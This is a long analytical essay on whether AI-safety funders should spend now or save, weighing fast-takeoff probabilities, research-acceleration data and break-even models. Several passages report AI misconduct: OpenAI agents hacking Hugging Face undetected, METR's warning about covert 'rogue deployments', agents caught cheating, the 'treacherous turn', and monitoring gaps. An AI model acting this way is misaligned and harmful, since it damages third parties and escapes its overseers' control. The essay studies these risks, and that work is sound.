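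The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Before October 2025, the company's models gained about 15 points a year on it. Since then they have gained about 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other companies' models lowers the ratio to 1.4. According to METR, 1.4 is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and then caught up, but too low if the competitors' earlier models were better tuned to these benchmarks.

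METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up, mostly by helping human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Earlier in 2026, Todd had judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. METR's finding is evidence against that judgment, at least for Anthropic.

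Anthropic's automation index divides the work of making models into 378 kinds of task and rates how much of each one Claude does. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work after a general request and a person approves the result. Globaia reports that the share Claude led rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, and that no part of the work was fully automated. Anthropic used Claude to make the ratings. They exactly matched staff ratings 59 percent of the time, while two staff members who rated the same task exactly agreed only 35 percent of the time.

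Anthropic also found that in one week of July, safety work used 6 percent of all research computing and 12 percent of the computing used by AI that did research. The second figure is far above the 0.1 percent in Cotra's pessimistic example, and it counts only work that helps safety more than capabilities. But it covers a single week before the late period, and the pressure to put everything into capabilities may be greater later.

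METR's result does not show that the loop sustains itself, because the calculation above also gives about a doubling for feedback that levels off. A Scheme article summarised by Globaia makes a similar point, that a one-time jump fits the data as well as a growing acceleration does. If the pace stays at double, 2027 will bring two years of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, a model by the AI Futures Project gives four to five years of progress in 2027, with some chance of far more.

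### Probabilities and what they refer to

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has changed its forecasts several times. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the project put the full automation of coding three to five years later than in its previous model, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before full automation. It shortened its timelines slightly in August 2026.

Globaia reports that in August even the most bullish forecaster in the group gave less than a 4 percent chance to progress as fast as METR later estimated. Either the group had been much too confident or METR's estimate is too high. By 10 November, all six members of the group expected AI to match the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would match or surpass top experts at almost every cognitive task before 2028, provided nobody deliberately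 slowed down. They called the analysis highly preliminary.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how much progress better software alone would bring once AI can fully automate AI research. Their simulation draws random values for three unknowns: the initial speed-up, the rate at which returns diminish, and the distance to the limits of what software can do. They put the chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year at about 60 percent, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20 percent.

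Estimates of the distance to the limits are especially speculative. Davidson and Houlden made theirs by asking people how much more efficient AI could become than the human brain. In a discussion of the paper, one of the two agreed that their range was probably too narrow and that a wider one would make very dramatic outcomes more likely.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey from August 2025, asked whether effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

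| Source | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | More than 3 years of progress in under a year, after full automation | about 60 percent |
| Davidson and Houlden | More than 10 years of progress in under a year, after full automation | about 20 percent |
| METR's survey, experts | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 20 percent |
| METR's survey, superforecasters | The same | 8 percent |
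| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI equals or surpasses top experts at almost all cognitive tasks before 2028 | 35 to 65 percent |

(Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments.)

None of these events is exactly a fast takeoff. The survey figures have a deadline, so someone who expects a fast takeoff in 2032 could give a low number. The AI Futures figures are about when AI reaches a certain level, and AI could reach it early and still take years to go far beyond it. The same is true of a prediction by Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 AI would be able to build its own successor without help.

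Three years of progress at recent rates is about 42 ECI points, or four fifths of the distance from GPT-4 to the best model of November 2026. It is unclear whether AI that far above a good human researcher would be "far beyond human ability", but AI with ten years of extra progress very probably would be. A timing model could therefore reasonably put the chance of a fast takeoff after full automation, if nobody slows it down, anywhere between Davidson and Houlden's two figures of about 20 and 60 percent. Both figures come from one model with guessed inputs, and METR's November finding is some reason to favour the upper half of the range.

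### The same year on different graphs

Whether the rise is abrupt depends on which graph is used. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length before they answer. Models without such training gained 6 points a year.

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this was above the trend up to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and a line that rises 14 points a year from there reaches about 167.5 fifteen months later, so Claude Fable 5.2 was a little under half a year ahead. On Anthropic's version of the index, a year of progress at 29 points instead of 15 puts the company about eleven months ahead of its old trend. Both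 leads are much smaller than the five-year jump in computer chess.

Even the smaller departures may partly reflect how analysts process the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* points out that if they carry the best score forward until a better model comes out, more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Epoch AI therefore prepared each dataset in four ways and fitted eight growth curves to each version.

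Progress looks much more dramatic on single benchmarks. The best score on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles, went from 18 to 98.5 percent. Tests like this exaggerate jumps because most of their problems are similarly difficult, so a model that can solve one can soon solve most of the rest. Once the score is close to 100 percent, the test can no longer show whether progress is speeding up.

The steepest graphs of 2026 measure how much people use AI. Willison (2026) discusses a chart of daily spending on coding agents by the median researcher at OpenAI. Spending was close to zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. It rose fourfold in the last few weeks, and Willison guessed that this was when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Use can jump without a jump in ability, because people hand over a task once AI is just good enough to do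 it. But use determines how much AI contributes to research, so a jump in use could come shortly before a faster rise in ability.

### Warnings of danger

The concrete signs of trouble that Hanson predicted appeared in 2026. That spring, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing.

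That report gave a general warning in May, two months before OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated how the agents had reasoned and worked together.

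OpenAI responded in part by pausing some of the training of its newest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. Over the following months, OpenAI agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company, and Amodei wrote a second essay about pacing AI progress. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, he set out what legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had already taken on its own.

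Governments acted most decisively on specific dangers with known remedies. By early December, US security agencies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and eight large technology companies had joined the government in urging a rapid switch to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the United States also had a national policy on screening nucleic acids, the material genes are made of. He also reports that senators were still calling for action on AI in general.

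Development did not slow much. Anthropic and OpenAI both released more capable models in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that they tied on the ECI. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. Hanson was right that visible failures would come early, and they led people to act. But his argument for waiting depends on the response being large enough, and nobody yet knows whether it is.

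The next failure may also be harder to notice. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform in August. Globaia reports that one automatic monitor blocks about one action in 47,000, and that a second flags around 100,000 records of agents' work each week. Only about 50 of these records reach a human reviewer. The system could miss a problem that the monitors do not recognise as serious.

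### Warnings of takeoff

None of these incidents showed when AI would outgrow human control or how fast that would happen. Agents that hack a company are dangerous whether takeoff is fast or slow. A funder deciding when to spend savings needs evidence about the pace of progress, and that evidence has come more slowly and been harder to get.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with automated research. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the report's conclusion and had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation. Six months later, METR estimated that the pace had doubled at Anthropic with no part of the work fully automated. Anthropic was aware of the general risk, and its *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors might make it harder for people to stay in control.

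The pace changed in about October 2025, a year before METR published its estimate. Part of this delay is unavoidable, because it takes several data points to distinguish a trend from chance. If models appeared at the same rate and varied as much around the line, three months of data would give an interval about eight times as wide as the one METR got from twelve months, which is too wide to detect a doubling of the pace. A tenfold speed-up would probably be detectable, but most of a fast takeoff could happen within those three months.

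Better measures would shorten the delay. OpenAI has published a graph of how well its models predict text early in training, and suggested that other companies do the same so that everyone can follow the pace. In September, Anthropic published its automation index for March to August and called for regular publication of such measures. But it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it thought this might help competitors. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

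People who saw the same assessment drew very different conclusions. AI Futures called it incredibly urgent to pause or greatly slow down development if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027. Scheme suggested that the assessment might show a one-time jump. Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, or might not. This is close to what Yudkowsky expected, with many warning signs but no agreement that the danger is real.

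Disagreement matters less to a funder who has chosen in advance which signal will trigger spending, but when the spending starts depends heavily on that signal. A funder who had decided to start when a leading company doubled its earlier pace would have started in November 2026, while one who had decided to wait for fully automated AI research would not have started yet.

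## How far the case for early work depends on the probability of a fast takeoff

Whether a funder should wait for a signal depends partly on how likely a fast takeoff is. Hanson argued in 2017 that for society as a whole, the decision to wait depends on little else. In his view, the best reason to work on AI risk so early was the possibility of a fast takeoff scenario called "foom", so people who think foom is unlikely should see much less value in early work.

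Foom is a fast takeoff that is also local. A small team finds a large improvement to its AI's design, the better system helps the team find further improvements, and within hours to months the system outdoes the rest of the world combined at some decisive task, such as stealing resources or improving itself. If the systems of five competing companies all went from human level to far beyond it in three months, that would be a fast takeoff without foom. Someone can therefore give foom a 3 percent chance and a fast takeoff a 40 percent chance.

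Hanson's argument depends on whether foom is local, because he relies on competition to control AI. Firms and governments are far more powerful than individuals, yet law, competition, social norms and politics keep most of them in check, even though outsiders know little about their inner workings. He expects the same checks to work on AI as long as no single system outgrows all the others.

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Robin Hanson was puzzled that so many experts rejected a fast takeoff ("foom") and still wanted early work on controlling AI. He argued that if an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending cars to passengers, the taxi firm would notice and replace it. An AI might also seize control of a firm or an army, but he pointed out that people have long experience of coups, and that a coup at one firm seldom threatens the others. Where bystanders could get hurt, he thought liability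 insurance would be enough.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 only partly fits this argument. Insurance could cover the damage that one company's agents do to another company. But liability works badly when nobody knows whose system did the harm, as was the case for a week after this attack ended.

### Reasons for urgency without foom

Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk on LessWrong, drafted a reply in August 2017 and posted it in early 2019. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* lists four reasons that do not require foom:

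- Property rights may not survive a large gap in ability between people and AI, even if many AIs share the gains.
- Making AI share human values is an extra and probably costly constraint on its design. If the first human-level systems lack those values, safer systems may never catch up.
- AI's share of the economy may grow slowly by the standards of AI but quickly by human standards.
- By the time everyone can see that the problem is hard, superintelligent AI may be close, and it could manipulate what people believe and want.

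The last two reasons depend on people having little time, so they apply to a short late period in which nobody wins outright. They address Hanson's doubts about foom, but someone who expects takeoff to last decades can still reject them.

The first reason explains why even a slow takeoff might end badly, but not why safety research should start early. Hanson made the same objection to a different argument in his AI Impacts interview. The second reason supports early work better because it sets an earlier deadline. If nobody can overtake the first systems, safety research has to be ready when companies deploy them, however long takeoff lasts after that. A commenter replied that developers have to make AI controllable anyway, since an uncontrollable AI is useless. On that view, only the harder goal of giving AI human values needs extra effort.

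Dai had another reason for starting early, which depends on neither takeoff speed nor arrival date. He thought the safest approaches required answers to hard philosophical questions, which might take a century to find even if people started at once, so a clear warning ten years ahead would come much too late. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much, and expected useful work to begin once people could see real systems.

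Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about AI and other subjects, had made a similar case in a 2015 essay, which LessWrong readers debated in *SSC discussion no time like the present for AI safety work*. He was more than 95 percent confident that AI would eventually far exceed human ability and that humanity's survival would then depend on the AI's goals. He was only about 50 percent confident that useful research was possible in 2015, and about as confident that people should start it then. His readers mostly attacked these last two claims. They suggested that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock up their punch cards.

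A fast takeoff was only one of Alexander's three reasons for not leaving the work to later researchers. Another was that the research could be slow. Philosophers had argued about Pascal's wager for 345 years without finding a general solution, and the survey median for human-level AI was then 25 years away. The third was the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while people can still stop it and stops behaving well once they cannot. Tests on weaker systems would then be misleading, and late work would be less relevant than it seemed.

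The treacherous turn may depend on a sudden jump in AI capability. According to a summary in the comments on *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, without one, people would presumably first see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail. The cheating that Chen and colleagues caught in their agents supports this, though nobody can know how many attempts they missed.

Many people who consider a fast takeoff unlikely still want early safety work. Adamczewski (2019) describes how the case for working on AI changed after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which combined the difficulty of alignment with a sharp jump in capability. Christiano and Katja Grace of AI Impacts dropped the assumption of a jump but kept the concern about alignment, because AI with the wrong goals could also take control of the future gradually. These newer arguments are less developed than Bostrom's and appear mostly in scattered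 blog posts. The view is older than these arguments. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) expected a soft takeoff, in which many parts of society adjust together, and still examined what a rogue AI might do.

### Hanson's long timelines

Bergal (2019), one of Hanson's two interviewers, thought much of Hanson's disagreement with people who worry about AI came from his expectation that human-level AI was at least a century away. In the discussion of Dai's post, someone quoted Christiano's estimate that AI had a 15 percent chance of making human labour obsolete within ten years and a 35 percent chance within twenty. Hanson called these predictions "crazy extreme" and said he would happily bet against them.

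If AI is a century away, the long wait is enough to justify saving money rather than spending it now, whatever the chance of foom. Money that earns 3 percent a year grows about 19-fold in a hundred years. Even if a funder could spend only a tenth of it once AI arrived, that tenth would be almost twice the original sum. Over five years, the same investment gains only 16 percent, and a tenth of it is worth far less than the original sum. So someone who now expects AI in the 2030s can't simply adopt Hanson's advice to wait, even if they share his doubts about foom. They need to compare spending and saving over that shorter period.

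### What a small probability adds

A commenter on Dai's post asked how likely foom would have to be to justify starting work sooner. The closest thing to an answer in the discussion was based on a 50 percent chance of foom and a tenfold growth in funding if it didn't happen. Its conclusion was that people should aim present work at foom, because more reluctant funders would take care of the other case. Under the 1/W rule, a tenfold difference in total work supports this advice whenever foom has more than a 9 percent chance.

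The earlier 50 to 1 example can give a fuller answer. Its inputs are invented, and none of the people quoted here made the calculations that follow. The marginal value of early work was 1/2 in a fast takeoff, where the total was 2 units, and 1/101 in a slow one, where it was 101. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, the expected value of one more unit of early work is

V = p/2 + (1 − p)/101

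| Chance of a fast takeoff | Expected value of early work | Share of that value from fast takeoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | none |
| 2 percent | 0.020 | 51 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.059 | 85 percent |
| 20 percent | 0.108 | 93 percent |
| 60 percent | 0.304 | 99 percent |

If a fast takeoff has a 2 percent chance of happening, it accounts for half of the expected value of early work, because a unit of that work does about 50 times as much good in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. Above about 10 percent, slow takeoffs contribute little of the value, so it is almost proportional to the probability of a fast takeoff. Raising that probability from 10 to 20 percent multiplies the value by 1.8.

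On these numbers, Hanson was right that the probability makes a large difference to the value of working on AI risk. Someone who lowers their estimate from 20 to 2 percent should value early work less than a fifth as much, which could easily be enough to make another cause look better. But the lower estimate doesn't settle whether a funder who already cares about AI safety should spend now or save, because it also changes the value of savings.

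In the interview, Hanson suggested that people who think about the future should divide their effort among scenarios roughly in proportion to each scenario's probability, with some extra weight for extreme consequences. Logarithmic returns lead to nearly the same rule, but it applies to all the work a scenario will ever receive, including late work. Suppose each unit of early work helps in only one kind of takeoff. If all the early work goes to fast takeoffs, they receive 2 units in total and slow takeoffs receive 100. That split matches the probabilities if a fast takeoff has about a 2 percent chance. At any higher probability, fast takeoffs receive less than their share even with all the early work. Someone who accepts Hanson's rule and puts the chance at 5 percent should therefore aim all present research at fast takeoffs.

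### Comparing early work with savings

The argument for saving is that people will know more later and that money invested now will buy more research later. To account for the greater knowledge, let a unit saved for the late period be m times as relevant as a unit of early work. In a fast takeoff, a funder may not be able to use all the savings, so let s be the share that becomes useful work in time. In a slow takeoff, assume for now that the funder can use all the savings.

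| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of early work | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| One unit saved | sm/2 | m/101 |

Saving gains (m − 1)/101 in a slow takeoff and loses (1 − sm)/2 in a fast one. The two choices are equally good when the probability of each takeoff, multiplied by the gain or loss in it, gives the same result:

p × (1 − sm)/2 = (1 − p) × (m − 1)/101

Rearranging this gives the break-even odds of a fast takeoff:

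p/(1 − p) = [(m − 1)/101] / [(1 − sm)/2]

Suppose m = 5 and s = 0.1. In a slow takeoff, saving gains 4/101, or about 0.04. In a fast takeoff, only a tenth of the savings becomes useful work, but that tenth is five times as relevant, so it does half as much good as early work. The loss is 0.25. Dividing 0.04 by 0.25 gives odds of about 0.16, or a break-even probability of about 14 percent. If a fast takeoff is more likely than that, the funder should spend now.

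An m of 5 fits Cotton-Barratt and Ord's guess that research during a slow takeoff could be several times more valuable than research in advance. An s of 0.1 matches the 10 percent that Cook and Corlouer assumed a funder could spend after an alarm. s can also include the chance of missing the alarm. For example, a funder who expects to recognise half of all fast takeoffs in time, and then to spend a fifth of the money, also has an s of 0.1.

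### What moves the break-even probability

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change from the first case | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None (m = 5, s = 0.1) | 14 percent |
| Late work is twice as relevant as early work (m = 2) | 2 percent |
| Late work is eight times as relevant (m = 8) | 41 percent |
| No savings are usable in a fast takeoff (s = 0) | 7 percent |
| A fifth or more are usable (s ≥ 0.2) | never reached |
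| A slow takeoff brings 10 units of late work instead of 100 | 59 percent |
| A slow takeoff brings 10 or 190 units, with equal chances | 43 percent |
| A fast takeoff brings 10 units of late work instead of 1 | 47 percent |
| Savings grow by 16 percent | 18 percent |
| Only half of the savings are usable in a slow takeoff | 6 percent |

If late work is only twice as relevant, the funder gains very little by saving in a slow takeoff, so even a 2 percent chance of a fast one justifies spending now. If late work is eight times as relevant, the funder gains more by waiting in a slow takeoff and loses less in a fast one. Ord's guess of "less than a tenth" would make m more than 10, and at s = 0.1 the funder should then save however likely a fast takeoff is. The readers who imagined Turing locking up punch cards would presumably also choose a high m. But Ord was thinking of research done decades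 ahead, and a shorter wait is a reason to choose a lower m.

The product sm is the amount of good a saved unit does in a fast takeoff, relative to a unit spent on early work. If sm is at least 1, saving is at least as good as spending now in a fast takeoff and better in a slow one, so spending now is not the better choice at any probability of a fast takeoff. With m = 5, sm reaches 1 when the funder can use 20 percent of the savings in a fast takeoff. Cook and Corlouer considered shares of up to 50 percent plausible.

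The right value of s depends on the type of research. One commenter on Dai's post argued that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources put into it and little on time. Another disagreed, comparing AI safety to general relativity, which fifty mediocre physicists could not have discovered as easily as one Einstein. A third guessed from software development that output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. Under that rule, a project that takes 600 people would need 360,000 to produce the same output in half the time. Late funding would then add very little, and s would be close to zero. The same commenter thought AI safety might be different if it needed one breakthrough that any small team could make, since each extra team would add its own chance of finding it.

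If slow takeoffs bring a tenth as much late work, the case for early work gets weaker. Early work becomes more valuable, but so do savings, which count five times as much. Saving then gains 4/11 in a slow takeoff instead of 4/101, and the break-even probability rises to 59 percent. In the original case, the funder's savings hardly matter in a slow takeoff because they add to a hundred units of other people's work, and this is where money is least needed.

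Uncertainty about that amount matters almost as much. If it could be either 10 or 190, the average is still 100, but savings do much more good in the case with 10, which raises the break-even probability to 43 percent. A funder who is unsure whether a slow takeoff would attract much outside work therefore has more reason to save than one who is certain of the average amount, as long as the savings remain usable in the bad case.

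The funder loses less by waiting if more late work gets done in a fast takeoff. With 10 units of late work instead of 1, perhaps because AI does much of the research, a unit of early work is worth 1/11 in a fast takeoff instead of 1/2. Saving still does half as much good as spending now, so waiting loses 1/22 instead of 1/4, and a fast takeoff has to be about 47 percent likely to justify spending now.

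Investment returns multiply the amount saved, so they have the same effect as a higher m. Five years of returns at 3 percent raise the break-even probability only from 14 to 18 percent.

Dai questioned whether money spent late would help even in a slow takeoff. He argued that once the danger is clear, AI safety will have plenty of funding but not enough qualified researchers, so extra savings will be hard to turn into work. If only half of the savings become useful work, the break-even probability falls to 6 percent. If only a fifth do, each saved unit does no more good than a unit of early work, and the funder has no reason to save. AI labour could weaken this argument, since a funder can buy it without training anyone.

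### Where early work wins at any probability

So far, the case for early work has depended on some chance of a fast takeoff. Two changes to the example remove that dependence.

One is a failed warning. In the invented figures used earlier for warnings, a slow takeoff whose warning failed brought only 5 units of late work, for a total of 6. Suppose the funder also never spends the savings in that case. With no chance of a fast takeoff, and a probability w that the warning fails, the break-even condition is

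w/6 = (1 − w) × 4/101

The solution is w = 0.19, so if a slow takeoff has more than a 19 percent chance of going unrecognised, a funder should spend now even if a fast takeoff is impossible. Conversely, a comment on Dai's post said that waiting can make sense in a fast takeoff, as long as people get enough warning and can move resources quickly.

Early work can also increase late work. In the earlier model, each 1 percent increase in early work raised late work by *a* percent, so the marginal value of early work in a slow takeoff was (1 + 100*a*)/101. A saved unit is worth 5/101 in a slow takeoff, so the two are equal when *a* = 0.04. If 10 percent more early work leads to at least 0.4 percent more late work, early work is at least as good as saving in a slow takeoff. It is already better in a fast takeoff, so *p* no longer affects the choice.

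This threshold is very low, which probably best explains why people who expect a slow takeoff can still favour early work. Recruitment and work on supervising AI could easily meet it, though solutions to narrow technical problems might not. Hanson replied in the interview that people should build up a field only shortly before they need it. His objection is strong if AI is a century away but weak if AI is five or ten years away, since training researchers and giving them experience can take that long.

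### When a better forecast would change a decision

Current estimates suggest a roughly 20 to 60 percent chance of a fast takeoff after AI fully automates AI research, if nobody slows it down. In the first case in the table, that whole range is above the break-even probability of 14 percent, so a more precise forecast within it would not change the decision. The same is true if late work is only twice as relevant. If a fifth of the savings are usable, the funder should save at any probability, so the forecast does not affect the decision in that case either.

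A forecast of the probability of a fast takeoff affects the choice between saving and spending if the break-even probability falls within the range of plausible forecasts. It does if a fast takeoff leaves time for 10 units of late work, or if the amount of late work in a slow takeoff is uncertain. With a break-even of 43 or 47 percent, someone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 30 percent should save resources for later, and someone who puts it at 60 percent should spend them early.

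The range also depends on the condition that nobody slows AI down. If companies or governments have a one in three chance of preventing a fast takeoff, it falls to between 13 and 40 percent. The lower end is then just below the break-even point of 14 percent, so a funder there should be nearly indifferent between spending and saving, and would lose little by choosing wrongly. Saving does about 18 percent more good than spending if the probability is 10 percent, while spending does about 20 percent more good than saving at 20 percent and 79 percent more at 60 percent.

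People also need to forecast the right interval. Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) forecasts several, all starting from AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge work. He gives a 25 percent chance that AI will be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields in less than a year. He also gives a 25 percent chance that in less than three years people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. His chance that this second interval lasts only months must therefore be 25 percent or less, and could easily be below 14 percent. The second interval is closer to the late period, because it ends when people lose control. A funder who used his forecast for the first interval might spend now, while one who used his forecast for the second might save.

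Learning about the other inputs can be worth as much as a better forecast. Suppose a funder puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 20 percent, and would learn from a perfect forecast that it is either 5 or 35 percent, with equal chances. The funder would save in the first case and spend in the second. On average, the money would do 12 percent more good than if the funder spent it without the forecast. If the chance instead stayed at 20 percent but the funder could find out whether s is 0 or 0.2, again with equal chances, that information would raise the average by 15 percent.

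Evidence about s may also be easier to get. A funder can ask research groups how quickly they could use a large grant, rehearse a rapid decision, or try to buy computing power in advance. These steps can increase s as well as measure it. At a 20 percent chance of a fast takeoff, raising s from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a saved unit 56 percent more valuable and changes the best decision from spending to saving.

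Researchers face a different choice because they cannot save their labour for later. Dai pointed out that not working on alignment today does not produce more alignment researchers in the future. Researchers could learn skills or earn money to donate, but many will do safety research either way, and for them the probability of a fast takeoff mainly affects which project they choose. Shlegeris argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* that in a slow takeoff, this choice depends on predicting which problems will become obvious to whom, and when.

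Suppose a researcher can work on a problem that matters only in a fast takeoff or on an equally important one that matters only in a slow takeoff. If the second problem will receive 100 units of late work, the first is the better choice whenever the chance of a fast takeoff is above 2 percent. If companies will neglect the second problem, so that it receives only 5 units, the threshold rises to 25 percent. The choice then depends on whether the chance of a fast takeoff is 10 or 40 percent, whereas with 100 units the first problem is better at either figure.

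## When a fast takeoff makes early work less valuable

Most of these calculations assume logarithmic returns, which make early work most valuable in a fast takeoff, where the total amount of research is smallest. But on some problems, extra work may not help much until a large amount has already been done. If a fast takeoff leaves researchers far short of that amount, an extra unit of early work could be worth less than in a slow takeoff.

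### The slope of an S-shaped curve

The spending model by Cook and Corlouer has an S-shaped success curve. If Q is the chance of success, the slope of the curve is

l × Q × (1 − Q)

where l sets how steep the curve is. The slope is the gain in Q from one more unit of preparedness, their combined measure of research and influence. It is largest when Q is 50 percent and small when success is very unlikely or nearly certain.

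In their medium setting, l is 0.1, and the chance of success, Q, would be 10 percent if AGI arrived this year. If a fast takeoff adds no late work, the slope stays at 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. If a slow takeoff brings enough late work to raise Q to 50 percent, the slope becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. Early work is then 2.8 times as valuable in the slow takeoff as in the fast one, compared with a fiftieth as valuable in the earlier logarithmic example. If late work raises Q to 90 percent, the slope is 0.009 again, and early work is equally valuable in either takeoff. If late work raises Q above 90 percent, early work is again more valuable in a fast takeoff.

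This also changes whether the funder should spend or save. The inputs that gave a break-even probability of 14 percent under logarithmic returns give 96 percent with slopes of 0.009 and 0.025. The funder should therefore save unless a fast takeoff is almost certain, because savings are now most useful in a slow takeoff, when the funder can spend them.

The result depends on how hard the problem is and how much late work happens in a slow takeoff. The next table gives the slope at Cook and Corlouer's three settings, with no late work and after late work has added 20 or 50 units of preparedness.

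| Setting | Q with no late work | l | Slope, no late work | Slope after 20 units | Slope after 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 percent | 0.20 | 0.0375 | 0.0099 | 0.00003 |
| Medium | 10 percent | 0.10 | 0.0090 | 0.0248 | 0.0054 |
| Hard | 4 percent | 0.05 | 0.0019 | 0.0046 | 0.0112 |
| Equal chance of each | | | 0.0161 | 0.0131 | 0.0055 |

At the easy setting, 20 units of late work in a slow takeoff raise the chance of success to 95 percent, so early work is almost four times as valuable in a fast takeoff with no late work. At the hard setting, even 50 units of late work leave the chance at 34 percent, and early work is nearly six times as valuable in the slow takeoff as in the fast one.

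Someone who thinks all three settings are equally likely should value early work 1.2 times as much in a fast takeoff as in a slow one if the slow one adds 20 units, and 2.9 times as much if it adds 50. Valuing early work less in a fast takeoff therefore requires some confidence that the problem is not easy. Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule assumes that people can't estimate the difficulty even to within a factor of ten, and anyone that uncertain has little reason to think one of these curves is more likely than the others.

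The reversal also requires that a slow takeoff bring only a moderate amount of late work. At the hard setting, early work is more valuable in a slow takeoff only if late work adds less than about 127 units, roughly five times the 26 units of research implied by Cook and Corlouer's spending figures for 2022. If a slow takeoff multiplied research a hundredfold, as in the 50 to 1 example, success would be nearly certain at all three settings, and early work would again matter mostly in a fast takeoff.

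More pessimistic views could still produce a large reversal. Cook and Corlouer describe a case in which AGI probably arrives around 2030, but a funder should save for the possibility that it arrives much later. The chance of success if AGI came immediately is only 0.1 percent, and l is 0.1. The slope is then 0.0001, so early work is 250 times as valuable if late work raises the chance of success to 50 percent. Their model recommends this kind of saving only occasionally, and in this case saving also requires a low discount rate and research that can largely replace influence.

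Greater difficulty raises the recommended spending if AGI is expected soon and lowers it if AGI is expected later. With a median AGI date of 2030, going from the easy to the hard setting raises average spending for the rest of the decade from about 25 percent of the fund a year to 35 percent. With a median date of 2050, it lowers spending from about 15 percent to less than 10, because a funder with decades to wait can save until the fund is large enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

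A fast takeoff might also be more likely to end badly whatever anyone does. Cook and Corlouer tell users to fill in the curve only for cases in which work can change the outcome, so the curve leaves out this possibility. If half of all fast takeoffs are hopeless in this way, early work in a fast takeoff is worth half as much on either kind of curve.

### When a new method replaces present systems

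So far, we have assumed that early work is equally relevant at either speed. But it may be less relevant in a fast takeoff if a new method causes the abrupt rise in AI capabilities.

The safety researcher Jan Leike, quoted in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, describes an earlier change of this kind. A few years before, AGI had seemed likely to come from agents that learned from scratch by playing games and maximising a simple score. Researchers would have had to teach these agents human values from scratch too. Large language models already contain a great deal of information about human values, which Leike thought made alignment much easier. A solution designed for the game-playing agents might therefore have been of little use.

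Cook and Corlouer guess that 1 to 30 percent of research on current language models would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. That is a loss of about 4 to 15 percent a year. (They give 3 to 12 percent because they divide by 38 years, although 2050 was 28 years away when they wrote.) A new method could cause the same loss within months.

In the logarithmic example, suppose a share r of all early work remains relevant and a fast takeoff brings one unit of late work. One more unit of early work is then worth r/(r + 1), compared with 1/2 if all early work remains relevant. If r is 30 percent, it is worth 0.23, which is still 23 times its value in the slow takeoff. If r is 1 percent, it is worth 0.0099, about the same as in the slow takeoff, so the 50 to 1 advantage disappears.

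These figures assume that every fast takeoff comes from a new method. If only a quarter do, and early work is useless in those cases, the ratio falls from 50 to about 38.

Such fast takeoffs may be in the minority. Tom Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives a tentative 6 percent chance of a substantial discontinuity around human level. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argued that new designs seldom bring sudden large gains while using far less computing power than the leading systems. And in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, the fastest takeoffs usually come from AI getting better at choosing and interpreting experiments, which does not require a new kind of system at the start. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, finds it plausible that present AI is poor at learning continually, and also that it needs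 too much data. Overcoming either limit could require a new method.

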